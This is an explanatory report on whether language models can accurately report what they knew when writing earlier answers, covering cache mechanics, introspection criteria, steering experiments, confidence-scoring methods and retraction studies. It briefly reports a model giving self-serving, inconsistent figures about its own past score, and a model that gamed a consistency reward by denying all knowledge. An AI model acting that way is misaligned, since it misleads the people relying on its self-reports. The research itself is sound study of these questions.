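# Can language models report what they knew when they wrote something?

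## What a model keeps from the moment of writing, and how its reports can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Suppose a user asks a model when a small town's library opened, and the model answers 1962. The user then pastes in a caption from the council archive that gives the year as 1958 and asks, "Did you know that when you wrote it?" The model replies, "No. I believed it was 1962 until you showed me the caption."

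The reply sounds like a memory, but a model with no memory of the moment of writing could produce the same words, because people usually say something like this after a correction. The reply may be correct, or it may be wrong, since the year 1958 could have been in the model's training data. Researchers who study such replies want to know whether they are correct and what the model drew on to give them, which is harder to find out.

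### Weights, context and cached state

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the ones before it. The facts stored in the weights are the model's parametric knowledge. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation. Anything else the model uses must be in its context, which includes the user's messages, any documents and the model's own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. A model's knowledge state at a given moment is what it could draw on from its weights and its context.

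*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model produces each token. With fixed weights, the tokens so far determine the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A rule then picks one, either by taking the highest score or by drawing at random from the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the history, and the process repeats. Two runs with the same weights and the same tokens are therefore in the same state, and any later difference between them comes from the random draw. The user's question is also added to the history, so the model answers it from a state that did not exist when it wrote "1962".

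Language models keep some results of their earlier computation. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. The numbers a transformer computes for a token in these layers are the token's activations. At each layer, the model also stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and combines the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This operation is called attention, and the stored keys and values are the KV cache.

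The cached entries for a token depend on everything that came before it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context or Knowledge* that the same question can leave different cached states depending on which document the model read first. If a model answers "Paris" after reading a sentence about Paris, it stores different numbers for that word than if it gives the same answer after reading a sentence about snow. Attention also runs only backwards, so the archive caption, which came later, cannot change the entries the model stored as it wrote "1962".

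The cache is the obvious place to look for a record of the model's earlier state, but in ordinary use it holds nothing that the model could not rebuild from the text. The text and the weights determine the cache, so running the same transcript through the same model again produces the same entries, apart from rounding. To find out whether a report depends on the cached state or on the text, an experimenter has to make the cache differ from the one the text would produce.

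Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did this by pushing a model's activations towards a pleasant or an unpleasant state while it wrote about one of two made-up places. They then switched the push off and asked the model to choose a place. For comparison, they ran the same transcript through the model with no push at all. Any effect that remains in the second run must come through the words, which they call the text channel. Any further effect from the cache kept from the first run comes through the hidden-state channel, and five of their seven models showed a robust effect of that kind.

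### What may be gone by the time of the question

The text of a conversation usually remains available to the model. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, so each new request has to include the earlier messages. The model can rebuild its cached state from this transcript. In a very long conversation, even the text can disappear. Anthropic offers a feature called compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary. If the model is then asked about a sentence from those parts, it can no longer see the original words.

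Reasoning text is less reliably kept. Many current models write out their working before they reply, often where the user cannot read it, and companies differ on how long it stays in the context. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for the GPT-5.5 generation, gives an example in which messages and replies carry over from turn to turn but the reasoning does not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a newer default, under which GPT-5.6 models can reuse reasoning from all earlier turns and older models only from the current one. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Claude Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, and removes it on their predecessors. Google's Gemini models carry their reasoning forward as encrypted representations that the developer's software must send back, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*.

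In the library case, the model's working may have contained the line "sources conflict, 1958 or 1962, go with 1962". If a product deletes the working, it removes the best evidence of what the model knew. It also changes the cache, because the model then rebuilds its entries for "1962" from a transcript without that line.

The model can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns developers that a router, or a fallback after a refusal, may switch a conversation to a different model, and that Anthropic's system drops any reasoning the new model cannot read. A user who then asks "did you know that?" is asking a model that did not write the sentence.

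### Re-reading, recomputing and trace reading

A model could answer the user's question correctly in several ways. Afendulev and colleagues distinguished three of them for a narrower question, whether an answer came from a document or from the model's own knowledge. The same distinction applies to reports about earlier states in general.

In re-reading, the model infers from the visible text what must have been the case. The transcript has "1962", then a caption with 1958, then the question. From that order alone, a reader would guess that the writer lacked the right date. A different model or a person could make the same guess.

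When the model recomputes, it checks only what it knows or would say now. If it can readily produce 1958 from its weights without relying on the caption, it reports that it knew; otherwise, it reports that it did not.

In trace reading, the model uses internal state left over from the earlier computation. The entries stored for "1962" might indicate that two dates were almost equally likely, or that the model was guessing with little basis. The model can attend to those entries when it writes later tokens, so its report could depend on them.

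| Route | What the report draws on | What should change the report |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The visible text | Editing the text |
| Recomputing | The weights and the present context | Changing what the model knows now |
| Trace reading | State left over from the time of writing | Altering that state while the words stay the same |

A model can combine these routes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, considered how a model might tell its own words from a prefill, meaning text that someone else has placed in its turn. The model could work out afresh what it would have said, or consult the prediction it had already computed. Lindsey treats these as the ends of a spectrum, since attention can reach any stage of processing in between. Afendulev and colleagues ask only whether re-reading or recomputing is enough to explain a report, and likewise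 leave open that each contributes something.

A correct report does not show how the model produced it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels equally well, so the models' success, which had looked like self-observation, could have come from the text alone.

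### Knowing then and knowing now

Because the weights do not change between the writing and the question, "did you know X then?" and "do you know X now?" have nearly the same answer for any fact that the weights hold. A model can therefore answer the first question by checking what it knows now. For example, it can correctly say that it knew the capital of France an hour ago, even if it retains nothing from that time.

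A model can have the correct date available and still write the wrong one. One phrasing of a question can bring out a fact that another doesn't. The random draw can also pick a date the model scored lower, so that it favours 1958 but writes 1962. A user who asks "did you know?" may mean either that the model could have drawn on the date or that the date made it into the answer, and an experimenter has to choose one meaning.

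When X arrives through the context, a moment we can call the reveal, the answer to one question no longer indicates the answer to the other. After the reveal, the model knows the date whether or not it knew it before, and recomputing gives the wrong answer unless the model can discount what the caption supplied. People do this badly. They tend to overstate what they knew beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

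An experimenter can check a language model's "No" by cutting the transcript off just before the reveal, running a fresh copy of the same model on what is left, and asking it when the library opened. Since tokens and weights determine the state, the copy starts from exactly the state that the original was in. Psychologists can't arrange this for human subjects. The "No" was right if the copy produces 1958 in two runs out of a hundred, but wrong if it produces 1958 in ninety.

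The method is limited because Shkolnikov's observation that a question creates a new state also applies to the copy. The copy's answer shows what the model would have said if asked, but not what was active inside it as it wrote. The copy also needs any reasoning text and instructions the original had. Without them, it starts from a different state and the comparison is no longer useful.

### Monitoring one's own states

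The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) defines metacognition as the ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes, and divides it into monitoring and control. Monitoring means judging one's own uncertainty, performance or progress, and control means acting on those judgments, for instance by choosing another strategy or putting in more effort. A model that registers that its date is a guess is monitoring, and if it then looks the date up or adds "around" before the year, that is control.

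A model's behaviour can be a misleading sign of whether it monitors its own uncertainty. A model that hedges every date looks careful but monitors nothing, while another may have a reliable internal signal of doubt and still state the year without hedging. Monitoring also has to concern the model itself. A model can say "The library did not open in 1962" from knowledge of the building alone, whereas "I was unsure when I wrote 1962" is about the model's own state when it wrote the date.

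Researchers disagree about how strict the criteria for using the word should be. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applies it to any internal signal that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, while Singh and colleagues reserve strong claims for a distinct process whose object is the model's other processing.

Lindsey proposed four criteria for calling a model's description of its own state introspective, and they are also useful for checking reports about the past. One is that the description must be accurate. Another is that it must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer-based language model only because it learned the phrase in training, the description is accurate but not grounded.

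The remaining criteria concern how the state influences the report. Internality requires this influence to occur inside the model, not through words the model has already produced. If a model writes several sentences about the sea and then remarks that it seems preoccupied with the sea, it may only be reading its own output. Metacognitive representation requires the model to register the state as its own before or while reporting it. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model could answer "I am thinking about love" simply because it was already inclined to say "love", without recognizing the state. Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated this criterion directly. The indirect evidence comes from questions that require a step beyond naming the concept, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought.

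Other researchers have turned the list into measurements. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests grounding by comparing untouched runs with runs in which the experimenters planted something in the model's activations. The experimenters then move the planted item to a new position and check whether the model's report changes with it.

Re-reading fails the internality criterion, however accurate the report is. Recomputing happens inside the model but uses the model's present state. If an experimenter altered the earlier state and left the words and weights alone, the report would stay the same, so it is not grounded in the state it describes. Trace reading can satisfy both grounding and internality, but that doesn't settle whether the model also represents the trace as its own earlier state.

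### The parts of a sound experiment

An experiment needs to establish the model's earlier state without relying on the model's own report. One way is to use the fresh copy. Another is to use a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, with labeled examples, to detect a property such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

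Experimenters can also install the state themselves. In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations or cached values to change its behaviour. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, built a direction for cats by contrasting a model's activations on prompts asking it to talk about cats with its activations on prompts asking it to talk about anything. A model steered with that direction brings up cats unprompted. Steering with a direction that represents a concept is called concept injection.

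Next the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant. The choice and timing of that change determine which route the experiment tests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fixed the wording of a first exchange in advance and steered the model only while it processed that exchange. They then asked it whether anyone had injected a concept. The words were identical in steered and unsteered runs, and the steering was off when the model answered, so any difference in its answers had to come through the cache. Afendulev and colleagues isolated the cache by taking two runs with different documents but the same question and answer, token for token, and copying the cached entries for the question and answer from one run into the other.

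The experimenter then questions the model, and the wording can determine the result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of phrasing and background reading on a single model, and its accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 84 per cent, so a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

An intervention may simply make the model say "yes" more often. To check for this, researchers apply the same steering and ask an unrelated question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, or they replace the meaningful direction with random noise of the same size. As a control in transplant experiments, they can copy a run's own cache back into itself, which should change nothing.

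The other worry is that the visible text reveals the answer. The control for this is an outside reader, either another model or a classifier, that sees only the text. Singh and colleagues define the requirement using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a text t, the model's internal states h and the label y that the model has to report, I(t; y) should be low and I(h; y) high. Taken literally, this condition is impossible for an unaltered model to meet, because its text determines its states, and a reader who knew enough about the weights could recover any information in h from t. The condition makes sense as a limit on what an outsider could extract in practice, or in experiments where the researcher has altered h directly.

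### Scoring the reports

Plain accuracy is a poor score. A model that answers "No, I didn't know" to every question will be right each time it did not know, and if the experiment consists mostly of such cases it will look excellent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, uses two rates. Here the hit rate is the share of cases in which the model says "I knew" when it did know. The false-alarm rate is the share in which it says "I knew" when it did not. The score is

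d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) about −1.28. Take a model that claims prior knowledge freely, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. Its d' is 1.28. A reluctant model with 50 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms also scores 1.28. The two lean in opposite directions and tell the cases apart equally well. A d' of zero means that the model cannot tell them apart at all. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, and small experiments need a correction for them.

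Type-2 sensitivity applies the same idea to a model's judgments of its own answers, measuring how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a version in which "yes, I was right" is a hit if the answer was correct and a false alarm if it was incorrect. This distinguishes a model's ability to tell when it knows something from how much it knows.

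Cacioli illustrates the difference between calibration and sensitivity with two imaginary models. One reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer and gets 90 per cent of them right. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but that doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The other is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 95 per cent confidence when right and 60 per cent when wrong. It is overconfident on average, but its confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which someone with perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration reports 100 per cent confidence whenever they are right and 99 per cent whenever they are wrong.

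Real models also show this split. Cacioli measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct could be removed by using the model's token probabilities, on a scale where 0 means none. On one set of trivia questions, the least accurate of four small models got 48 per cent right and scored 0.30, while the most accurate got 63 per cent right and scored 0.15. A second set of questions showed no overall relation between accuracy and this score. Many psychologists use a different statistic, meta-d', which expresses type-2 sensitivity in the units of ordinary d'. It requires a task with two possible answers, so it does not suit open questions such as when a library opened. Cacioli used it on such questions in an earlier version of the paper but later dropped it.

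Type-2 sensitivity does not show how the model arrived at its report either. A model that checks an old answer against its weights will sort right from wrong about as well as those weights allow, even with no access to how confident it was at the time. For the score to be evidence about the earlier state, an experimenter needs cases where past and present confidence differ, for instance because a later document has settled the question.

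## Recovering an earlier answer the model can no longer see

A model that recomputes an earlier answer needs neither the answer itself nor the cached state behind it, so researchers can measure how well recomputing works by removing both. They record a model's answer in one conversation, then test whether the model can still act on that answer in a second conversation without either.

### The Second Chance Game

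In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) compares a model recovering an earlier answer it can no longer see to a person retaking a test after forgetting their answers, with a marked sheet that shows only which ones were right. For each question, you would notice what answer comes to mind and pick a different one if the sheet shows you got that question wrong.

Ackerman first tested each model and recorded its answers. The questions came from two sets, 447 hard science problems from the GPQA benchmark and 500 obscure factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, both prepared in multiple-choice and short-answer form. In the game, the model gets a question again in a new conversation, with its earlier answer blanked out and the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." It gets this message even if its first answer was right. A model that could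 work out what it had said would change its answer every time.

Some answers change for no better reason than that the prompt has changed. To measure this, Ackerman ran the game again with a neutral message, "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again," and removed the instruction about giving a new answer. The score compares the two change rates:

lift = (change rate when told "incorrect" − change rate when told "lost") / (100% − change rate when told "lost")

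Suppose a model changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral message and 50 per cent after the message that it was wrong. The increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, which gives a lift of 0.375. A model that changes its answers equally often after both messages has a lift of zero.

Many of the models scored above zero, and the newer and larger ones tended to score higher. But the best of them changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. This is strangely poor, because a model with no idea what it had said could change its answer 75 per cent of the time by picking one of four options at random, and all the models were well below that.

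### Other ways to change an answer

A higher change rate could also come from strategies that involve no knowledge of the first answer. Ackerman tested for three such strategies on the multiple-choice questions, using the twelve model versions with available token probabilities.

Every model with a raised change rate gave new answers that were right more often than chance on questions it had first got wrong, so these models were not choosing at random.

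A model might instead pick an option it finds implausible, reasoning that it can't have chosen that one before. Such a model would seldom switch to the option it had ranked second in the original test, but most models switched to their second choice more often than to any other option. An interim report on the same experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, gives some of the rates. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it took its former second choice 57 per cent of the time on the science questions and 71 per cent on the factual ones. With three options left, chance would be 33 per cent. GPT-4o's rate on the science questions was 44 per cent, with an interval reaching down to 35, so the evidence for that model is weak. Ackerman could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, was picking implausible options.

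The last possibility is that the model becomes more erratic. Ackerman checked this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 had higher entropy in the game than in the original test, so noise could account for their extra changes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had lower entropy in the game, which noise cannot explain. Ackerman doubts that a model can add noise on purpose and points out that higher entropy is also compatible with self-prediction. The odd setting may confuse some models.

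Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the tests on both sets of questions. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed them all on the science questions only. Because the first three are all OpenAI models, Ackerman suspects that a company's training methods matter as well as a model's size.

A model could still pass these tests by treating "incorrect" as a hint that the obvious answer is a trap, and moving to the next most obvious. It would then prefer its second choice, beat chance and stay decisive without predicting anything about itself. A useful control would tell the model that somebody else's hidden answer was wrong. If it changed its answer just as often, the original result would be weak evidence of self-prediction.

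The pattern of changes also fits self-prediction badly. A model that could identify its first answer should avoid it most reliably on questions where it had been confident, because that answer is easiest to predict. Ackerman instead found more changes on questions where the model had been uncertain. The interim report, which covered fewer models, found the opposite, so this finding is less secure than the change rates.

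*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city, received advice from a fictitious second model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers left the first answer in the transcript in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its mind 32.5 per cent of the time when its answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blanked out, it never changed its mind. So a model that stands by an earlier answer may be following the text in the transcript, since the same model with the same weights quite often gives a different answer when that text is hidden.

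### Acting on confidence without stating it

In Ackerman's other experiment, the Delegate Game, the model has to judge how likely it is to be right, which is easier than recovering the answer itself. The idea comes from animal research, where a monkey may be allowed to skip a trial if it is unsure. The model first sees how often a fictitious teammate was right on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score.

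Ackerman checked whether models kept the questions they had answered correctly in the original test and handed over the others. The analysis corrected for visible signs of difficulty, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When Ackerman used the entropy of the original answer, a closer stand-in for confidence, instead of its correctness, the correlation for the best model was near 0.5.

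Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well as confidence did, and models misread those signs. Several, for example, handed over more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what its stronger member would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones did better in both games, so current models may well exceed these figures.

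When the prompt allowed it, some models explained their decisions and made claims about the past in doing so. Claude Opus 4.1 had not received any marks for its first 50 answers, yet it put its score at 22 per cent in one reply and 64 per cent in another. Ackerman notes that it seemed to adjust the figure to suit the decision it was about to make.

When handing a question over, Grok 3 often volunteered the answer it would have given. It generally repeated its original answers more consistently when it had been surer of them. For example, it again named "Fenerbahçe Grundig", which it had originally given with a probability of 0.62, but it named Carlos Thays where it had originally given "Francisco Tamburini" with a probability of 0.29. In the Second Chance Game, where the task was to avoid its old answers, Grok 3 did not raise its change rate on the same short-answer questions, even though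 it could regenerate many of those answers.

### Asking a model whether it knows

A more direct test is to ask the model whether it knows the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, first released in February 2026, pairs a direct question, such as "Which city does David Soul come from?", with a meta question, "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The model gets the two questions in separate conversations, because in a shared one it could look at its answer and judge whether it seemed right, which is a different task.

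Raw agreement is the share of questions where the model says "yes" and gets the answer right or says "no" and gets it wrong. This obvious score is misleading, as an invented example with 1,000 questions shows.

| Reply to the meta question | Model A, answer right | Model A, answer wrong | Model B, answer right | Model B, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I know" | 864 | 96 | 400 | 100 |
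| "No, I don't" | 36 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 |

Model A's replies agree with its results on 864 + 4 = 868 questions, or 87 per cent, and Model B's on 800, or 80 per cent. But Model A replies "yes" to 96 per cent of questions whether it gets them right or wrong, so its replies carry no information about which ones it got right, and its d' is zero. Its agreement is high because it gets most questions right and nearly always replies "yes". Model B replies "yes" to 80 per cent of the questions it gets right and 20 per cent of those it gets wrong, which gives a d' of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68.

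Real models come close to Model A. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7 per cent of the trivia questions correctly and reached 90.7 per cent agreement, so it would have scored higher by saying "yes" every time. The published rates imply that it claimed to know about 97 per cent of the questions it got right and 88 per cent of those it got wrong. Its type-2 d' was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude was much more likely to say "no", claiming to know roughly 84 per cent of the questions it got right and 53 per cent of those it got wrong. Small open models had lower d' values, from 0.04 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.64 for Qwen2.5 7B.

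### Training the judgment

Ordinary training has trouble improving this match because it adjusts a model on one conversation at a time, and the match depends on two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* instead uses an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of the model and adds a little random noise to each copy's weights. It then asks every copy both questions and moves the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A "yes" scores 2 points if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a "no" scores 1 point in either case.

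The model gets points for right answers because, when the researchers rewarded only the match, it learned to answer "I don't know" to every direct question and deny knowing anything. This made it perfectly consistent but useless. The researchers had to slow the training down to avoid this.

Training with the combined reward brought d' to between 0.89 and 1.02 in all five small models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, d' rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 42.9 to 41.9 per cent, so the model's judgment improved without any gain in knowledge. Training the same model for accuracy alone raised d' only to 0.24.

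The model might have learned which topics sound familiar. To test this, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B answers to questions about invented events until it got about half of them right. They then trained its judgment on ordinary trivia, and its d' on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised the meta question on them. Familiarity with the subject from earlier training can't explain this improvement, which was smaller than the one on trivia.

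Training for related goals helped less. One method teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. It worked well by its own measure, but d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Another method teaches a model to match its stated confidence to its average accuracy. On Qwen2.5 3B, it cut the average calibration error from 73 to 2 per cent but raised d' only from 0.29 to 0.41.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to do without correct answers. The model invents tasks, judges eight times whether it could do each one, and earns a reward when the judgments agree. On an outside test of telling answerable from unanswerable questions, two small models improved by about 6 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. However, a model can earn this reward while being consistently wrong about itself, and Kale and Dhami had to filter out tasks that the model was using to get easy agreement.

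### When the knowledge changes

Psychologists call a person's sense that they could produce an answer, before it comes to mind, a feeling of knowing. Asher Koriat argued that people infer this from whatever clues come to mind and cannot directly see what their memory holds. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to models in a purely behavioural sense. Before a model answers a question, they ask whether it can answer correctly. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The untrained Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.52 at the smallest size to 0.82 at the largest.

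Fu and colleagues then taught the models new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the feeling of knowing got worse in six, so a model can learn an answer without gaining a matching sense that it knows it. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5 3B, which went from 39 to 51 per cent correct while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The remedy is to save the model at several points while it learns and train the judgment against what the model can answer at each point. In the main experiment, on Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary teaching lowered AUROC on questions held back from training from 0.69 to 0.52. The full method, which also changes how the facts are taught and rewards the judgment together with the answer, raised it to 0.81. An existing technique does equally well on a model that has learned nothing new, so the method's advantage is in keeping up with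 changes in what the model knows. The judgment also needs retraining as the model learns more. After three rounds of new facts, a judgment trained only in the first round had fallen from 0.80 to 0.75, while one retrained each round stayed at 0.80.

The same study contains the best evidence that such a judgment responds to how consistently the model gives an answer, even when the answer is wrong. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions that their trained model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its feeling of knowing averaged 0.41 on questions where it gave a different wrong answer nearly every time, and 0.81 where it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

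Fu and colleagues also placed short texts in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer. Unrelated words cut the average score from 0.60 to 0.18, even though accuracy went up slightly. False sentences on the right subject raised the score to 0.77, while accuracy fell from 40.8 to 39.7 per cent. They did not run these tests on an untrained model, so their training may have created the sensitivity or only preserved it.

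### Recomputing and reports about the past

The models in these experiments had no record of the relevant answer, except where Kumaran and colleagues left the first answer in the transcript. Without a record, they could be right only by recomputing or by picking up clues in the question. The results therefore give a baseline for judging reports about the past. If a model in a long conversation reported which of its earlier answers it really knew with a d' of 0.9, that would not by itself show memory, because GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did as well on trivia with no earlier answers to remember. Before crediting the model with memory, an experimenter should ask it the same questions in a fresh conversation and check that its reports in the original conversation are more accurate.

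Recomputing also makes useful mistakes. It tends to fail when the first answer was an unlikely draw, as with Grok 3 and Francisco Tamburini, and when the surrounding text has since changed. In the library example, the user has pasted in a caption about the library's opening. If the model responds to related text as Fu and colleagues' model did, the caption will strengthen its present feeling of knowing, independently of the date it supplies. A model that relies on that feeling to answer "did you know that when you wrote it?" will tend to say yes, even if it had only been guessing.

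## Taking back a wrong answer without being asked

A model can write an answer and then add, without being prompted, that the answer is wrong. Unlike when a user corrects it, the model receives no new information between the answer and the retraction, so it must be drawing on its weights, the text of its answer, or state left over from writing it.

### Finding mistakes the model could recognise

A model that fails to retract a wrong answer may not know that the answer is wrong. Yang and Jia, in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), built a test that excludes such cases. They asked models to name people who fit two conditions, such as being a politician and being born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago, they asked it in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. They kept the case only if the model replied "Chicago", contradicting its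 first answer.

The model then receives the original question followed by its own wrong answer, as if it had just written that answer, and continues from there. It may stop, or it may add that Clinton was born in Chicago. A second model judges whether the first one took the answer back. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 77 of 80 examples.

A second set of questions asks for a child of a named parent, such as Joe Jackson. Models usually can't answer these, although they can often name the parents of a famous person. Both sets also include right answers, to measure how often a model takes back a correct one. Because the models gave few right answers, Yang and Jia added some from the answer key, but only ones the model confirmed in separate questions.

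They report two scores:

recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

The three main models are small ones from 2024 that answer without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Recall, birthplace questions | Precision, birthplace questions | Recall, parent questions | Precision, parent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
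| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models let at least 74 per cent of these mistakes stand, but the answers they did retract were usually wrong. The parent questions inflate the precision of Qwen and Olmo, because those sets contained 1,000 wrong answers and far fewer right ones. Larger models do better. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reached 53 per cent recall on birthplace questions, with 91 per cent precision.

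The wording of the question matters about as much. Recall rose to 46 per cent when the request to Llama 3.1 8B began "Can you name" and fell to 6 per cent when it ended "Just name one". The 26 per cent figure therefore applies to one phrasing and is a poor guide to how many of its mistakes the model could recognise.

### A signal that predicts retraction

Yang and Jia trained probes to tell true answers from false ones, using the model's activations on unrelated questions, and then applied them to the answers in the retraction test. The readings predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. When the model did not retract a wrong answer, the probes tended to class it as true, although one would expect a low reading for an answer like "Hillary Clinton", since the model can say that Clinton was born in Chicago. This pattern appeared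 in all three small models and, more weakly, in the 70B model.

Yang and Jia call the reading the model's momentary belief, as distinct from the parametric knowledge that the separate questions reveal. They argue that a model fails to retract "Hillary Clinton" because at that moment it believes the answer is correct.

Ordinary uncertainty does not explain the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy of the answer's tokens predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. Counting how often the same answer came up in five attempts predicted retraction only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.533.

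### Changing the signal

To test whether the signal causes retraction, Yang and Jia steered the models towards "false" or "true" as they processed the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards "false" raised recall from 26 to 93 per cent, and steering towards "true" cut it to under 1 per cent. Qwen and Olmo responded the same way.

Steering towards "false" did not make the model better at finding its mistakes, though. Precision fell to 52 per cent on a test in which half the answers were right. The published rates imply the following figures for Llama on the birthplace questions, with 601 wrong and 601 right answers.

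| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 26% | 3% | 1.26 |
| Steered towards "false" | 93% | 87% | 0.32 |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% | 1.35 |
| Fine-tuned to give a verdict | 85% | 24% | 1.73 |

Without steering, the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones moderately well but rarely retracts any. Steering makes it retract nearly all of them and removes most of its ability to distinguish right from wrong answers. This is good evidence that the steering direction controls retraction, but it does not show that the signal normally carries accurate information about mistakes.

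Steering works partly by changing whether the model keeps writing. Steering towards "true" makes it more likely to end its reply straight after the name, while steering towards "false" makes it add details such as a birthplace, which may expose the mistake. Yang and Jia therefore added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue. Steering towards "false" still raised recall from 57 to 97 per cent, so it does more than keep the model writing.

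They next tested how the steered answer affects the later words. The model might attend more to the name, or the name's tokens might carry different content. To tell which, they copied components from a steered run into an unsteered one, again with "is" after the answer. Copying the attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each token, raised recall only from 57 to 59 per cent. Copying the value vectors of the answer's last token raised it to 98 per cent, as much as full steering.

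These value vectors are part of the KV cache. The two runs had the same words but different cached values, so re-reading cannot explain the change in retraction. State left over from an answer can therefore affect whether a model takes it back, which is what trace reading requires. But the experimenters created that state artificially, and the steered model rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. In ordinary use, the model may rely much less on such state.

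In a smaller test, Yang and Jia applied the same direction to 188 school maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong, steering the model around the point of its first mistake. In one problem, a computer restarts partway through a download, which must then begin again. Without steering, the model wrote that only the remaining 60 per cent was left to download. With steering, it wrote the same phrase, then added that the download had to restart, and went on to solve the problem. Steering towards "false" led it to solve 38 per cent of the problems, but steering towards "true" also led it to solve 18 per cent, so some of the gain probably comes from disturbing the calculation in any way.

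### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and Jia also trained the models to follow each answer with either "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On new birthplace questions, recall rose to 85 per cent in Llama and Olmo and 79 per cent in Qwen, with precision between 78 and 89 per cent.

The old steering direction still worked after this training. Pushing the fine-tuned Llama towards "false" made it reject every wrong answer and almost every right one. The original probes, without retraining, now tracked correctness more closely. Yang and Jia conclude that training made the models' momentary beliefs more accurate and left the link between belief and retraction in place.

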